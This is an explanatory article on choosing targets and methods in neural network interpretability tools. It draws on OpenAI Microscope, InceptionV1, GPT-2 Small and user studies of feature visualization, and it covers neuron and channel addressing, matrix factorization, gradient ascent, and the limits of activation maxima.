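# Choosing the target and method in neural network interpretability tools

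## The two choices an interpretability tool asks for

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Some of this research only compares the network's inputs with its outputs, while the rest examines the network's internals. Users of software for examining internals must choose a *target*, which is the part of the network to examine, and a *method*, which is the procedure to apply to it. For example, a researcher studying an image classifier might choose one detector halfway through the network as the target. The method might be to collect the photographs to which that detector responds most strongly.

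Neural networks need examining because nobody writes their internal workings by hand. In an interview with the technology publisher O'Reilly, an interpretability researcher described language models as grown rather than programmed. Training adjusts a model's parameters, often billions of them, until the model performs well on its data, and people then have to work out how it does so.

### Parameters, activations and gradients

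A neural network performs a long chain of arithmetic. Its parameters are numbers that are learned during training and stay fixed afterwards. Most are weights, which determine how strongly one internal quantity affects another. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input, so they change with each new image or sentence. The computation runs in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's activations into new ones.

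A neuron is one entry in a layer's list of activations. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe how the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier that interpretability researchers have studied closely, get their values. The network takes a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer and passes it through a function called ReLU, which replaces any negative number with zero:

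new activation = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

The a's are the earlier activations, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant that training also sets. Suppose three earlier neurons have activations 2, 0 and 1, the weights are 0.5, −1 and 3, and b is zero. The sum and the new activation are both 4. If the last weight were −3, the sum would be −2 and the new activation would be 0.

A gradient measures how fast one number changes when another changes slightly. In the first case above, the gradient of the new activation with respect to the first earlier activation is 0.5, which is its weight. In the second case it is 0, because a small nudge leaves the sum below zero and ReLU still outputs 0. Software can chain these calculations backwards through many layers. Training adjusts the parameters using the gradient of the network's error with respect to them. Gradient-based interpretability methods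 mostly hold the parameters fixed and measure how an output or internal activation depends on the input or on other activations.

### The parts of an image network

InceptionV1 sorts images into 1,000 classes. *Summit* (2019), which presents a visualization system for such networks, lists nine main layers, named in order: mixed3a and mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, and mixed5a and mixed5b. Each is the last step of a module of parallel convolutional layers.

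Convolution means that the network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* explains that the same neurons run on each patch of the previous layer, so one image yields many activation vectors per layer. A layer's output is like a stack of maps, one for each *channel*, which is a single detector applied everywhere. Each point on a map corresponds to a position in the image. A layer with 500 channels on a 14 by 14 grid has 98,000 activations, and strictly speaking, each is a separate neuron, meaning one channel at one position. The 500 activations at a single position form an activation vector that describes that patch of the image.

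The difference between a channel and a neuron matters in practice because a channel can be active in one corner of an image and inactive everywhere else, so saying that a channel fired on a photograph doesn't specify where. For example, InceptionV1 has a family of channels in mixed3b that respond to curved lines, each responding most strongly to a different orientation. *Curve Detectors* reports that they fire at only 10% of positions.

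### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of activations, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer computes a result from the stream and adds it to the stream, whereas an InceptionV1 layer replaces the old values with new ones.

A typical layer has a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention heads carry information from one token position to another. Each head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that determines how much it takes from each position. The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of values, applies a function similar to ReLU, and compresses the result back into the stream. Language-model researchers usually use "neurons" to mean the values in that expanded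 middle step.

Token positions in a transformer are much like image positions in a convolutional network, since the same weights apply at every position. But attention heads have no close counterpart in InceptionV1, so they need different visualizations. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers plot attention patterns to understand heads, and plot a neuron's activation across a text to work out what the neuron does. It also warns that people over-generalize from such visualizations, and that any claim based on them needs further experiments.

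### OpenAI Microscope

In April 2020 the AI company OpenAI released Microscope, a website of ready-made pictures of the insides of image networks. In the launch post, OpenAI said it covered every significant layer and neuron of a few "model organisms", by analogy with the handful of species that biologists study in depth. OpenAI gave the number of networks as eight at the start of the post and nine further down, without explaining the difference. InfoQ reported eight, while VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* reported nine. The collection included InceptionV1, ResNet v2 and the older AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. In total, the networks had hundreds of thousands of neurons, according to a passage from the Microscope site quoted in The Next Web's *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of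 popular neural networks* (2020).

The Microscope site was based on two concepts, a location in a model and a technique, which is its word for a method. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Microscope To Better Understand Neural Networks* quotes the site's description of the location as where the user points the instrument and the technique as the lens. KDnuggets' *OpenAI Open Sources Microscope and the Lucid Library to Visualize Neurons* (2020) uses AlexNet to illustrate the choice of location. The user opened the network, selected a layer such as conv5_1 from those displayed, and saw the detectors in that layer.

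Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020) listed four lenses. Feature visualization produces an artificial image optimized to make the chosen detector respond as strongly as possible. Dataset examples are fragments of training images that drew the strongest responses. Synthetic tuning curves, which come from neuroscience, plot the response to a series of artificial test patterns. The fourth is DeepDream, a 2015 program known for its hallucinatory pictures.

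OpenAI had computed all of Microscope's images in advance. Visualizing a network systematically can take hundreds of hours of processor time, and OpenAI claimed in its launch post that having the results online let researchers look up a neuron in seconds rather than minutes. But anyone who wanted a combination that OpenAI had not prepared had to write code, for instance with Lucid, the open-source library that had generated the images.

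Microscope represented each network as a graph, with layers as *nodes* and the links between them as *edges*. Every node contained hundreds of *units*, which OpenAI called roughly analogous to neurons. The analogy is loose because a unit here is a channel, which covers all image positions at once. The Lucid sample code that KDnuggets printed also uses "neuron" loosely. One example has a comment about visualizing a neuron, above a line that passes the address "mixed4a_pre_relu:476". The next has a comment about "another neuron", but its code calls a function named "channel" with the same layer and the number 465. The address also specifies a location, since "pre_relu" means the value before ReLU sets negative numbers to zero.

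### A claim with addresses in it

OpenAI's launch post gave an example of the intended use. One researcher might tell another that 4c:447 in InceptionV1 is a car detector built from a wheel detector, 4b:373, and a window detector, 4b:237. The part before the colon is the layer, so 4c means mixed4c and 4b means the layer just before it. The number after the colon identifies the unit.

Each of these addresses was a link, so a sceptical colleague could open 4b:373, check whether the images it responded to most strongly all showed wheels, and check the other two units the same way. The link also identified the network, which was useful because, as OpenAI mentioned, people working on InceptionV1 could confuse five versions of it. Without such addresses, a reader who fails to find the car detector cannot tell whether the claim is wrong or they are looking at a different unit or network.

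Pictures alone, though, can support only the three labels. The claim that the car detector draws on the other two detectors is about weights. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made this claim about the car detector in mixed4c, saying that wheels excite it at the bottom of the image area it covers and car windows excite it at the top. In a convolutional network, the weights between two channels form a small grid, with one weight for each relative position. If the claim is true, the weights from the wheel channel should be positive in the lower cells of the grid, and those from the window channel should be positive in the upper cells. Many of the channels these researchers discuss are separated from the previous layer by two convolutions, the first of which reduces the number of channels. Olah and colleagues therefore multiply the two sets of weights together, a simplification that ignores the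 ReLU between them.

They also propose a stricter test. Someone who understands a *circuit*, a group of detectors and the weights that connect them, should be able to predict the effect of changing those weights. This makes the claim about cars falsifiable, unlike a general statement about how InceptionV1 recognizes vehicles.

An address ensures that people are talking about the same unit, but that unit can have more than one meaning. Olah and colleagues describe unit 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They found no subtle property shared by all three, and feature visualization showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. Researchers call such units *polysemantic*. If one polysemantic neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine individually.

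In the layer after its car detector, InceptionV1 spreads the information about cars over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves neurons, which works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Because no single unit 4d:*n* is a clean car detector in that layer, specifying one would take a *direction*, a weighted combination of units treated as one quantity. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports that most neurons in language models also seem to perform many distinct functions. To address this, the researchers train models in which most weights are zero and each neuron keeps only a few dozen connections.

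### Where the lens fits

In a passage about Microscope's design that Synced quoted, OpenAI wrote, "Most of the techniques we use are useful only at a specific resolution." For example, a user can apply feature visualization to a unit but not to the node that contains it. *Resolution* here means how finely one divides the values at a location. One can treat the output of mixed4c as a single target, divide it into channels, or divide each channel into the neurons at its separate positions.

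The restriction exists roughly because an optimizer needs a single number to maximize. A unit can provide one, but a layer produces thousands, with no set rule for combining them. DeepDream usually combines a whole layer's activity into a single score, but the resulting image no longer isolates any one detector. So whether a layer can be a target for this kind of optimization depends on what the user wants to learn from the image.

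Later tools have kept the form of Microscope's addresses but changed what they point to. *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research*, which introduced a website for exploring language models, shows an entry for GPT-2 Small, residual stream, layer 9, feature 21474. This address resembles 4c:447, but 21474 can't be a coordinate of the residual stream, which has only 768. The number refers to an entry in a dictionary that researchers obtained by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the model's activations. They had to apply this method before they could examine the feature.

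Some targets and methods cannot be combined, as with OpenAI's restriction on feature visualization, whereas an ordinary microscope accepts any lens over any part of the slide. In the Neuronpedia entry, the target does not exist until a method has produced it. How far can a user choose the target and the method independently, and when they cannot, what about the target or the method limits the combination?

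## Specifying a target: location and resolution

Microscope's address for the car detector, 4c:447, was enough to find a page on a website. To read a single activation inside the network, a researcher has to specify more:

- the model, including the version and its trained weights
- the point in the computation, such as the output of mixed4c after ReLU
- the input, or set of inputs, that the model processes
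- the image position or token position
- the index of the value to read there, or the weights of a direction

The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) expresses most of this in one symbol, n_ℓᵗ(x), which is the activation of neuron n in layer ℓ at token position t when the model processes input x.

Researchers often leave some of these entries open on purpose. The address 4c:447 covers every image and every position, so it specifies a detector rather than a single activation. A method applied to the detector then needs a source of images and a way to combine the positions.

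The first two entries specify the location, and the resolution can vary independently. The whole output of mixed4d and a single channel of that output have the same location but different resolutions. Channel 100 of mixed4c and channel 100 of mixed4d have the same resolution but different locations, as do the values of one channel before and after ReLU.

### The block of activations in an image network

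*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes a layer's stack of channel maps as a cube, with one neuron's activation in each cell.

A layer's output is usually far from cube-shaped. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues), which introduced InceptionV1 under the name GoogLeNet, lists the output of mixed4d as 14 × 14 × 528. The 528 channels come from four parallel branches, which contribute 112, 288, 64 and 64. The layer has 14 × 14 = 196 positions, and so 196 × 528 = 103,488 neurons. These figures assume the network's standard input of 224 × 224 pixels. A larger image would produce a larger grid, and so more neurons, but still 528 channels.

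Which of two layers is larger can therefore depend on the resolution. According to the same paper, mixed3a has 256 channels and 200,704 neurons, while mixed5b, the last of the nine main layers, has four times as many channels (1,024) but a quarter as many neurons (50,176).

The block of mixed4d divides in several ways:

| Slice | Number of slices | Activations in each | What one score per slice hides |
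|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 1 | 103,488 | Which detector, and where |
| Position | 196 | 528 | Which detector |
| Channel | 528 | 196 | Where |
| Neuron | 103,488 | 1 | Nothing |

Slicing alone discards nothing, since the slices together still contain every activation. Information is lost when a method reduces each slice to one score. Attribution, which divides credit for an output among parts of the network, often does this. A heatmap of the positions that favoured "labrador retriever" sums the contributions of all channels at each position, so a viewer can't tell whether an ear detector or a snout detector was responsible. Scores for whole channels show that the ear detector mattered but not where it detected an ear.

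Computing scores for both positions and channels doesn't always show how much each channel contributes at each position. Suppose a layer has two positions, left and right, and two channels, ear and snout. In one image, the ear channel contributes 2 on the left and 1 on the right, while the snout channel contributes 0 on the left and 1 on the right. In another, the ear channel contributes 1 on the left and 2 on the right, while the snout channel contributes 1 on the left and 0 on the right. Both images give totals of 2 for each position, 3 for the ear channel and 1 for the snout channel, even though the evidence from ears is mostly on the left in the first image and mostly on the right in the second.

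Scoring each neuron separately would avoid the problem, but *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* rejects this as a way to present results because no one could look through tens of thousands of neurons. Even several hundred channels can be overwhelming.

### Groups of neurons

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues wanted to divide a network's activations into fewer pieces while losing less information. They expected this to be possible because many channels and positions are active together, and many others are barely active. To find these pieces, they used matrix factorization, a family of techniques for approximating a large table of numbers with smaller ones.

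For mixed4d, the first step is to flatten the block into a table A with 196 rows, one per position, and 528 columns, one per channel. The factorization then looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to A:

A ≈ W × H

W has 196 rows and k columns, and H has k rows and 528 columns, where k is the number of groups the user chooses. Each group has a column in W, which shows how strongly it is present at each position, and a row in H, which shows how much of each channel it contains. With six groups, the two tables hold 4,344 numbers instead of 103,488.

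The researchers chose non-negative matrix factorization, which allows no negative numbers in W or H. This suits activations that have passed through ReLU, which are never negative. The restriction makes the approximation less efficient, but the groups seemed to the researchers more independent and meaningful. They report this as their experience, not as a measured result.

The user also has to decide what the groups should reproduce. Groups fitted to activations summarize what the network detected, those fitted to gradients favour whatever would change the network's behaviour, and those fitted to attribution scores favour whatever caused the current output. All of these groupings lose some information, and each is fitted to one image, so the next image needs new groups. An address such as "mixed4d, group 3" can therefore be interpreted only with the image and the fitted tables, whereas "mixed4d,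 channel 3" refers to the same detector for every image.

### A grammar for interpretability displays

The same article, published two years before Microscope, separates what a display shows from how it shows it. In its scheme, each element of a display shows *content*, such as activations or attribution scores, in a *style of presentation*, such as a heatmap or feature visualization. The content belongs to a *substrate*, which is a layer divided into *atoms*. Operations can filter the content or project it onto another substrate.

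The semantic dictionary, one of the article's displays, shows how the terms fit together. It lists the neurons that are most active at a chosen point in a photograph and puts a picture beside each, so a viewer sees a floppy ear or a patch of fur instead of an index. The substrate is a hidden layer with neurons as its atoms, the content is their activations, and the style of presentation is feature visualization. Replacing activations with attribution scores changes the content but not the substrate.

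The layer in this grammar corresponds to the location, and the atoms to the resolution. Content and presentation together make up most of a technique in Microscope. The match isn't exact, because feature visualization is a technique in Microscope but a way of presenting something else in the grammar.

Matrix factorization makes substrate and content harder to separate. The groups are atoms, so they belong to the substrate, but if the user fits them to attribution scores, the substrate depends on the content it is supposed to carry.

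A more recent survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), makes a similar division for language models. It defines a set of "interpretable objects", with a mathematical shape for each, before describing methods. It also lists the objects to which each method applies. For example, gradient-based scoring applies to inputs, activations and parameters, because software can compute a gradient with respect to any of them.

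### The ladder of targets in a transformer

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) organizes interpretability research by the kind of target studied. It calls a target a mediator, a term from the study of causation for an intermediate quantity through which a cause produces its effect. Its list runs from a few coarse targets to many fine ones: whole layers, submodules (the attention block and the MLP), attention heads, neurons, sets of neurons, directions and subspaces.

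GPT-2 Small, an openly available language model, shows how quickly the numbers grow. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists default settings of 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. Modular's *Step 01*, part of a tutorial on building the model, makes the MLP's middle step four times as wide by default, which gives 3,072 neurons per layer.

| Target | Number in GPT-2 Small | Values at one token position |
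|---|---|---|
| Layer output | 12 | 768 |
| Submodule output | 24 | 768 |
| Attention head output | 144 | 768 |
| MLP neuron | 36,864 | 1 |
| Set of neurons within one MLP | 2³⁰⁷² | Up to 3,072 |
| Direction at one location | Infinite | 1 |
| Subspace at one location | Infinite | 2 or more |

The counts treat a target as the same at every token position. GPT-2 Small accepts up to 1,024 tokens, and on an input of that length its 36,864 MLP neurons have about 37.7 million separate activations. *Exploring Llama-3-8B MLP Neurons* reports 458,752 neurons for that newer model, about 12 times as many as in GPT-2 Small.

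The number of possible targets jumps at sets of neurons because each of n neurons can be either in a set or out of it, which gives 2ⁿ sets, counting the empty one. Ten neurons form 1,024 sets. For the 3,072 neurons of one GPT-2 MLP, the number of sets has 925 digits. A program could in principle list all these sets, but it could never finish testing them.

Mueller and colleagues write a direction as

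d = α·a₁ + β·a₂ + … + b

where the a's are activations and α, β and b are constants. If α is 1 and everything else is 0, the direction is simply the first neuron. Because the weights can take any value, even two neurons have infinitely many directions, one for every angle in the plane, compared with four sets.

Neurons and sets of neurons are *basis-aligned*, which means a user can pick them out by index. For most directions, the user also needs values for α and β, which are not in the original network. Researchers usually get these values by training something extra, such as a classifier or a sparse autoencoder.

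A subspace generalizes this to several directions, which some information seems to need. Mueller and colleagues cite research that found language models representing the days of the week in a circle. A circle takes two directions to describe. Projecting it onto one flattens it into a line, and if Sunday lies at one end of that line, Monday and Saturday land on the same point.

Barez and colleagues define a feature as any geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and affects how the model expresses it, which allows for curved surfaces as well as straight directions. They also warn that finding one structure doesn't rule out others. For example, a direction that controls whether a model refuses requests may be only part of how the model represents refusal.

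Despite its order, the ladder isn't a single scale of resolution. The attention block and the MLP produce their outputs at different points in the computation, so moving between them changes the location. Like a neuron, a direction gives one number, but that number may depend on all 3,072 neurons in the MLP. Channels divide a layer's output into separate parts, whereas each attention head produces a full-width vector. The attention block's output is the sum of these vectors, so all 12 heads in a layer can contribute to the same coordinate of the residual stream.

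That addition also makes "layer 9" ambiguous as a location. Barez and colleagues show that the residual stream after any layer equals the original token vectors plus everything the attention blocks and MLPs have added so far. A tool that reads the stream after layer 9 therefore also includes contributions from all the earlier layers, while a tool that reads the output of layer 9's MLP gets only what that MLP added.

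### Connections and parameters

Some targets are connections rather than activations, such as those from InceptionV1's wheel and window detectors to its car detector. Researchers who describe a model as a circuit treat such connections as edges in a graph whose nodes are components or features.

A connection can be a fixed set of weights, such as the small grid between two channels, or a flow of information that occurs on particular inputs. The second meaning is especially important in transformers. Each head adds its output to a shared stream, so it can influence every head in later layers. GPT-2 Small has 9,504 such pairs of heads, with no separate weight for each pair.

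The target also depends on the choice of inputs. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits that reproduce a model's performance across a whole dataset from circuits that explain its answer to one query. A connection that matters for one query but contributes little on average could appear in the circuit for that query and be missing from the circuit for the dataset.

Parameters are simpler to specify because they stay the same for every input. A weight is identified by its model, matrix, row, and column, with no need for a sentence or token position. Zhang and colleagues include weight matrices among their objects. They also follow earlier researchers in multiplying a head's query and key matrices. The product is a useful target because it governs how strongly the head attends from one position to another, even though the model stores only the two separate matrices.

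*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* suggests parameters and training examples as further substrates for its grammar. A display using training examples might show which photographs had done most to make an ear detector fire. A training photograph can influence a network but isn't part of it, so it isn't a target as defined here.

### Neurons and attention heads as hard cases

"Neuron" is the least reliable word in these addresses. Lucid's sample code uses it for a whole channel, while *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses it for one cell of the block. The layer mixed4d has 528 neurons by the first usage and 103,488 by the second. The difference matters little for finding out what a detector responds to, because every cell in a channel applies the same weights. The pictures can still differ, because neurons in an early layer respond to only a small area of the image, so a picture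 made for a whole channel shows many of them tiled together, as the appendix to *Feature Visualization* explains. The two usages give different answers about where a detector fired or how many neurons were active.

An MLP neuron in a language model covers every token position, so it is closer to a channel than to a cell. Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" more broadly, for any coordinate of any activation vector. In GPT-2 Small, that includes the 768 coordinates of each layer's output. Zhang and colleagues instead define a neuron by two sets of weights, one that determines what it responds to and one that determines what it writes to the residual stream. Each set has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small.

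Defining a neuron by two sets of weights doesn't work for every model. Llama 3 uses a gated MLP, in which each middle value is the product of two numbers computed with separate weights. Each neuron has three sets of weights. If the two numbers are 0.5 and 4, a tool could report 0.5, 4 or their product, 2, as the neuron's activation. The address therefore has to specify the point in the computation as well as the index.

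An attention head presents a different difficulty because it has several outputs. On a ten-token sentence, a head in GPT-2 Small produces a 10 × 10 pattern of attention weights and adds a vector of 768 numbers to the residual stream at each position, or 7,680 numbers in all. A researcher who names only "layer 9, head 6" hasn't specified which of these outputs they mean, or identified the single number that some methods need. Mueller and colleagues note that heads almost always have more than one function, and that dividing a head's output into smaller subspaces may make those functions easier to explain.

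Some newer designs make the boundaries between components even less clear. Barez and colleagues list Llama 3 among the models with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values, so changing a key affects every head in the group. DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of the available MLPs. A neuron in an MLP that the token skips has a valid address but no activation for that token.

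## What a method requires of its target: feature visualization

Programmers describe a function by what it accepts and returns. A square-root function, for example, takes one number and fails if given a list. Similarly, each interpretability method accepts targets in a certain form, needs other things besides the target, and returns a particular kind of result.

| Method | Form of target | What else it needs | What it returns |
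|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | One number | Gradients with respect to the input | An artificial input |
| Dataset examples | One number | A collection of inputs | The inputs with the highest values |
| Attribution | One number to explain, and parts to share the credit | An input and, in many versions, gradients | A score for each part |
| Probing | A vector | Many inputs with labels | A classifier and its accuracy |
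| Intervention | Any values that software can overwrite | Replacement values, often from a second input, and an output measure | The change in that measure |

Probing means training a small classifier to predict a label from a network's activations. For example, in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) kept the parameters of six vision networks fixed and trained classifiers to predict image categories from their activations.

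A probe can also take a single neuron, since one number is a vector with one entry. But feature visualization can't use a vector until someone decides how to turn it into one number.

### Gradient ascent on an image

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the goal as

x* = arg max (a(x) − R(x))

where x is an image, a(x) is the target's activation on it, and R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural. The search usually starts from random noise and repeats a small update:

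x ← x + ε₁ ∂a/∂x − ε₂ ∂R/∂x

The two ε's set the step sizes.

For example, suppose an image has only two pixels, p and q, both at brightness 0.5, and the target activation is max(0, 3p − q), which starts at 1. The gradient is 3 for p and −1 for q. With a step size of 0.1 and no penalty, one update brightens p to 0.8 and darkens q to 0.4, which doubles the activation to 2.

If p had started at 0.1 instead, 3p − q would have been −0.2. ReLU would have output 0 with a gradient of 0, so the optimizer would have had no direction to move in. Reading the target before ReLU, as with Lucid's address "mixed4a_pre_relu", avoids this problem.

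According to *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), feature visualization applies to any network in which software can compute the gradients it needs. Text poses an extra problem because tokens are discrete, so an optimizer can't slightly alter the word "cat" the way it can make a pixel slightly brighter.

Maximizing the activation alone usually produces noise that strongly activates the target but that a person can't recognize as anything. Nguyen and colleagues show one such image, which a version of AlexNet classified as a bell pepper. *Feature Visualization*, the 2017 article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, links the noise partly to pooling and to convolutions that skip positions, both of which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

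Researchers reduce the noise with regularization, which means any penalty or constraint that favours more natural images. Penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels works but also softens real edges. Researchers can also shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each update, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep growing. Some researchers search only among images that a separate generative network can generate. This gives the most realistic pictures, but viewers can't tell which details come from the network under study and which from the generator.

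### Getting one number from many

*Feature Visualization* lists five quantities to maximize:

| Objective | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Neuron | `layer_n[x,y,z]` |
| Channel | `layer_n[:,:,z]` |
| Layer (DeepDream) | `layer_n[:,:,:]²` |
| Class logit | `pre_softmax[k]` |
| Class probability | `softmax[k]` |

Here n is the layer, x and y give the position, z is the channel and k is the class. A colon stands for every value along that dimension.

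In mixed4d, the channel formula selects 196 numbers and the layer formula selects 103,488. Software usually averages a channel over its positions, which loses little because the numbers all come from the same detector. The layer's numbers come from 528 different detectors, so how they are combined affects the picture much more.

DeepDream changes an image to increase the sum of a layer's squared activations. In a layer with two detectors, activations of 4 and 0 have the same sum as activations of 2 and 2, but the first pair scores higher because its squares add up to 16 rather than 8. Squaring also makes the push on each detector proportional to its current activation, so detectors that already respond to the starting image grow fastest, while a detector at exactly zero gets no push.

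The values can also be combined in other ways. The software library Xplique lets users maximize either the mean of a layer's values or the mean of their absolute values, according to its documentation page, also called *Feature Visualization*. For activations of 3 and −3, the first gives 0 and the second gives 3.

Feature visualization only requires a way to turn the target's activations into one number. It can therefore run on a whole layer, despite Microscope's rule, although the image shows only what excites the layer overall. Xplique also accepts directions and weighted sums of several objectives, so the target doesn't need to be basis-aligned.

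A class's logit and its probability are both single numbers that an optimizer can maximize, but they are different targets. The logit is the network's raw score for the class, and softmax converts all the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If there are two classes and both have a logit of 2, each has a probability of 50%. Lowering one logit to −1 raises the other class's probability to 95%, even though that class's logit is still 2. An optimizer can therefore raise the probability of "cat" by removing signs of dogs from the image.

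Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better-looking images by maximizing logits, the raw class scores, than by maximizing softmax probabilities, though they suggest that softmax may simply be harder to optimize through. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image that maximizes the logit for "hartebeest" will probably also produce a high logit for "impala", another antelope, and may not show what distinguishes the two. They recommend softmax for users who want an image specific to one class.

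### Dataset examples

To find dataset examples, a researcher runs a set of images through the network, records the target's activation on each, and keeps the images with the highest activations. This also requires a single number per image, but no gradient, so it works on targets whose gradient is zero or unavailable, as long as the software can read their values.

The researcher can find only images that are in the collection, and Nguyen and colleagues note that the most informative one may not be there. If the top image shows a bird on a branch, it may be unclear whether the target responds to the bird or the branch. People often look at the top nine images, but these may all show only one of several things that activate the target.

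*Feature Visualization* argues that optimization can separate the cause of a response from things that only accompany it. Nothing in the objective rewards drawing a branch, for example, if it doesn't raise the activation. But regularization makes the image more like natural images, and strong regularization can bring the branch back. Dataset examples let a researcher look at moderate activations as well as extreme ones, whereas optimization normally produces only the extremes.

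### Polysemantic neurons

Unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to both cats and cars, meets every formal requirement of feature visualization. It outputs one number and has a gradient, and the optimizer returns a picture. But a user who sees one picture may conclude that the unit detects only what that picture shows.

Starting again from different noise often doesn't help, because the searches tend to end in similar images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert instead optimize several images together and add a *diversity term*, which rewards the images for differing from one another. They first describe each image by how strongly pairs of channels respond at the same positions:

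G_ij = Σ layer_n[x,y,i] · layer_n[x,y,j]

The sum runs over all positions. The diversity term increases as the images' tables of G values become less similar. For unit 4e:55, the resulting pictures showed cats, foxes and cars.

Diverse pictures can also correct a simpler mistake, which is misreading a unit from a single picture. A single picture for unit 143 in mixed4a shows eyes and downward curves, which suggests that the unit detects the top of a dog's head. The diverse pictures include some without eyes and one with upward curves, so the researchers concluded that the unit mostly detects fur texture. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this and included a spoon similar in texture and colour to dog fur.

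The diversity term can add unrelated details to the images, such as eyes, or split a concept in unnatural places. The user also has to choose how many images to make and how strongly to push them apart, without knowing how many meanings the unit has. The researchers took units like 4e:55 as evidence that neurons may be the wrong targets for understanding a network, in which case better images would not fully solve the problem.

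### Testing whether the pictures help people

Barez and colleagues propose measuring an explanation's usefulness by how much more often people correctly predict a model's behaviour with it than without it. Several groups had already tested feature visualization in roughly this way.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed ten people reference images for channels of InceptionV1. Nine of the images activated the channel strongly and nine activated it as little as possible. Participants then had to pick which of two new photographs activated it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references, 92% with photographs, and close to chance with no references. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than others.

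The test images were photographs, which might seem to give photographs an unfair advantage as explanations. The researchers reply that the pictures are meant to explain how the network handles natural images.

Colin and colleagues found a more serious problem with this kind of test. Participants can score above chance by ruling out the photograph that resembles the weakly activating references. The researchers repeated the test for two networks but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's range, which should have told participants almost nothing. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. An earlier study had scored ResNet-50 as the more interpretable of the two, by 83% to 80%. Measured from these baselines, ViT-B/32 scores higher, by about 26 percentage points to 23.

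This makes the 82% score hard to accept as it stands, and three of Borowski and colleagues' participants said that the weakly activating images were important to their choices. Photographs' advantage over synthetic images looks more reliable. In one condition of the second experiment, people saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, and they scored 73% with a photograph and about 65% with a synthetic image.

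In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the claim that synthetic images made by optimization isolate what causes a channel to activate. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated an InceptionV1 channel and covered a different area of each with a grey or coloured square. Participants chose the copy that still activated the channel more. If the claim is true, people who have seen the channel's synthetic images should be especially good at spotting which square covers the part of the photograph that activates it.

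Participants were right about 68% of the time with synthetic references and 60% without any. With photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, they scored 66% or 67%. A rule that ignored the channel and chose the copy with the main object least covered scored 63%. The square had a fixed size and may not have covered the relevant detail precisely, but the test showed no sign of the special advantage that researchers had claimed for optimization.

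Both of these studies used photographs that produced extreme activations. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, also tried less extreme ones. Their main experiment covered 767 units in nine networks and again found photographs more helpful than synthetic images. For two of the networks, they then kept the reference images the same but replaced the most strongly activating test photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of each unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs and fell close to chance when they were synthetic. Seeing what activates a unit most strongly therefore barely helped people judge images just below the top of its range.

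Colin and colleagues later designed tests in which participants did not have to choose between two images. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and heatmaps showing where the target was active. They then either clicked where they expected the target to be active in a new photograph or described what it detected. The targets were sparse autoencoder features, chosen to avoid polysemantic neurons.

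On the clicking test, where chance is 50, features from ViT-B, an ordinary image classifier, scored 86. Features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model of similar size, scored 71, yet the people describing them were the most confident. Everyone saw all three kinds of evidence together, so the results don't show how much the synthetic images contributed. They do show that the same presentation can work well for one network and poorly for another, and that people's confidence is a poor guide to how well it worked.

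### What a maximum leaves out

Even a perfect optimizer would find only the input with the highest activation. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) examines how much that input reveals about all the others.

Suppose a target's activation depends only on the brightness of one pixel, going from 0 for black to 1 for white without ever falling as the pixel gets brighter. At medium grey the activation could be 0.05 or 0.95, and the pictures of the minimum and maximum would look the same in both cases. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, having these two pictures and their activations doesn't guarantee that you can tell even whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Among the types of function they consider, the pictures and activations guarantee exact prediction only for constants and for straight-line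 functions of a single input variable. The proof only rules out a guarantee, so the pictures may still often help in practice.

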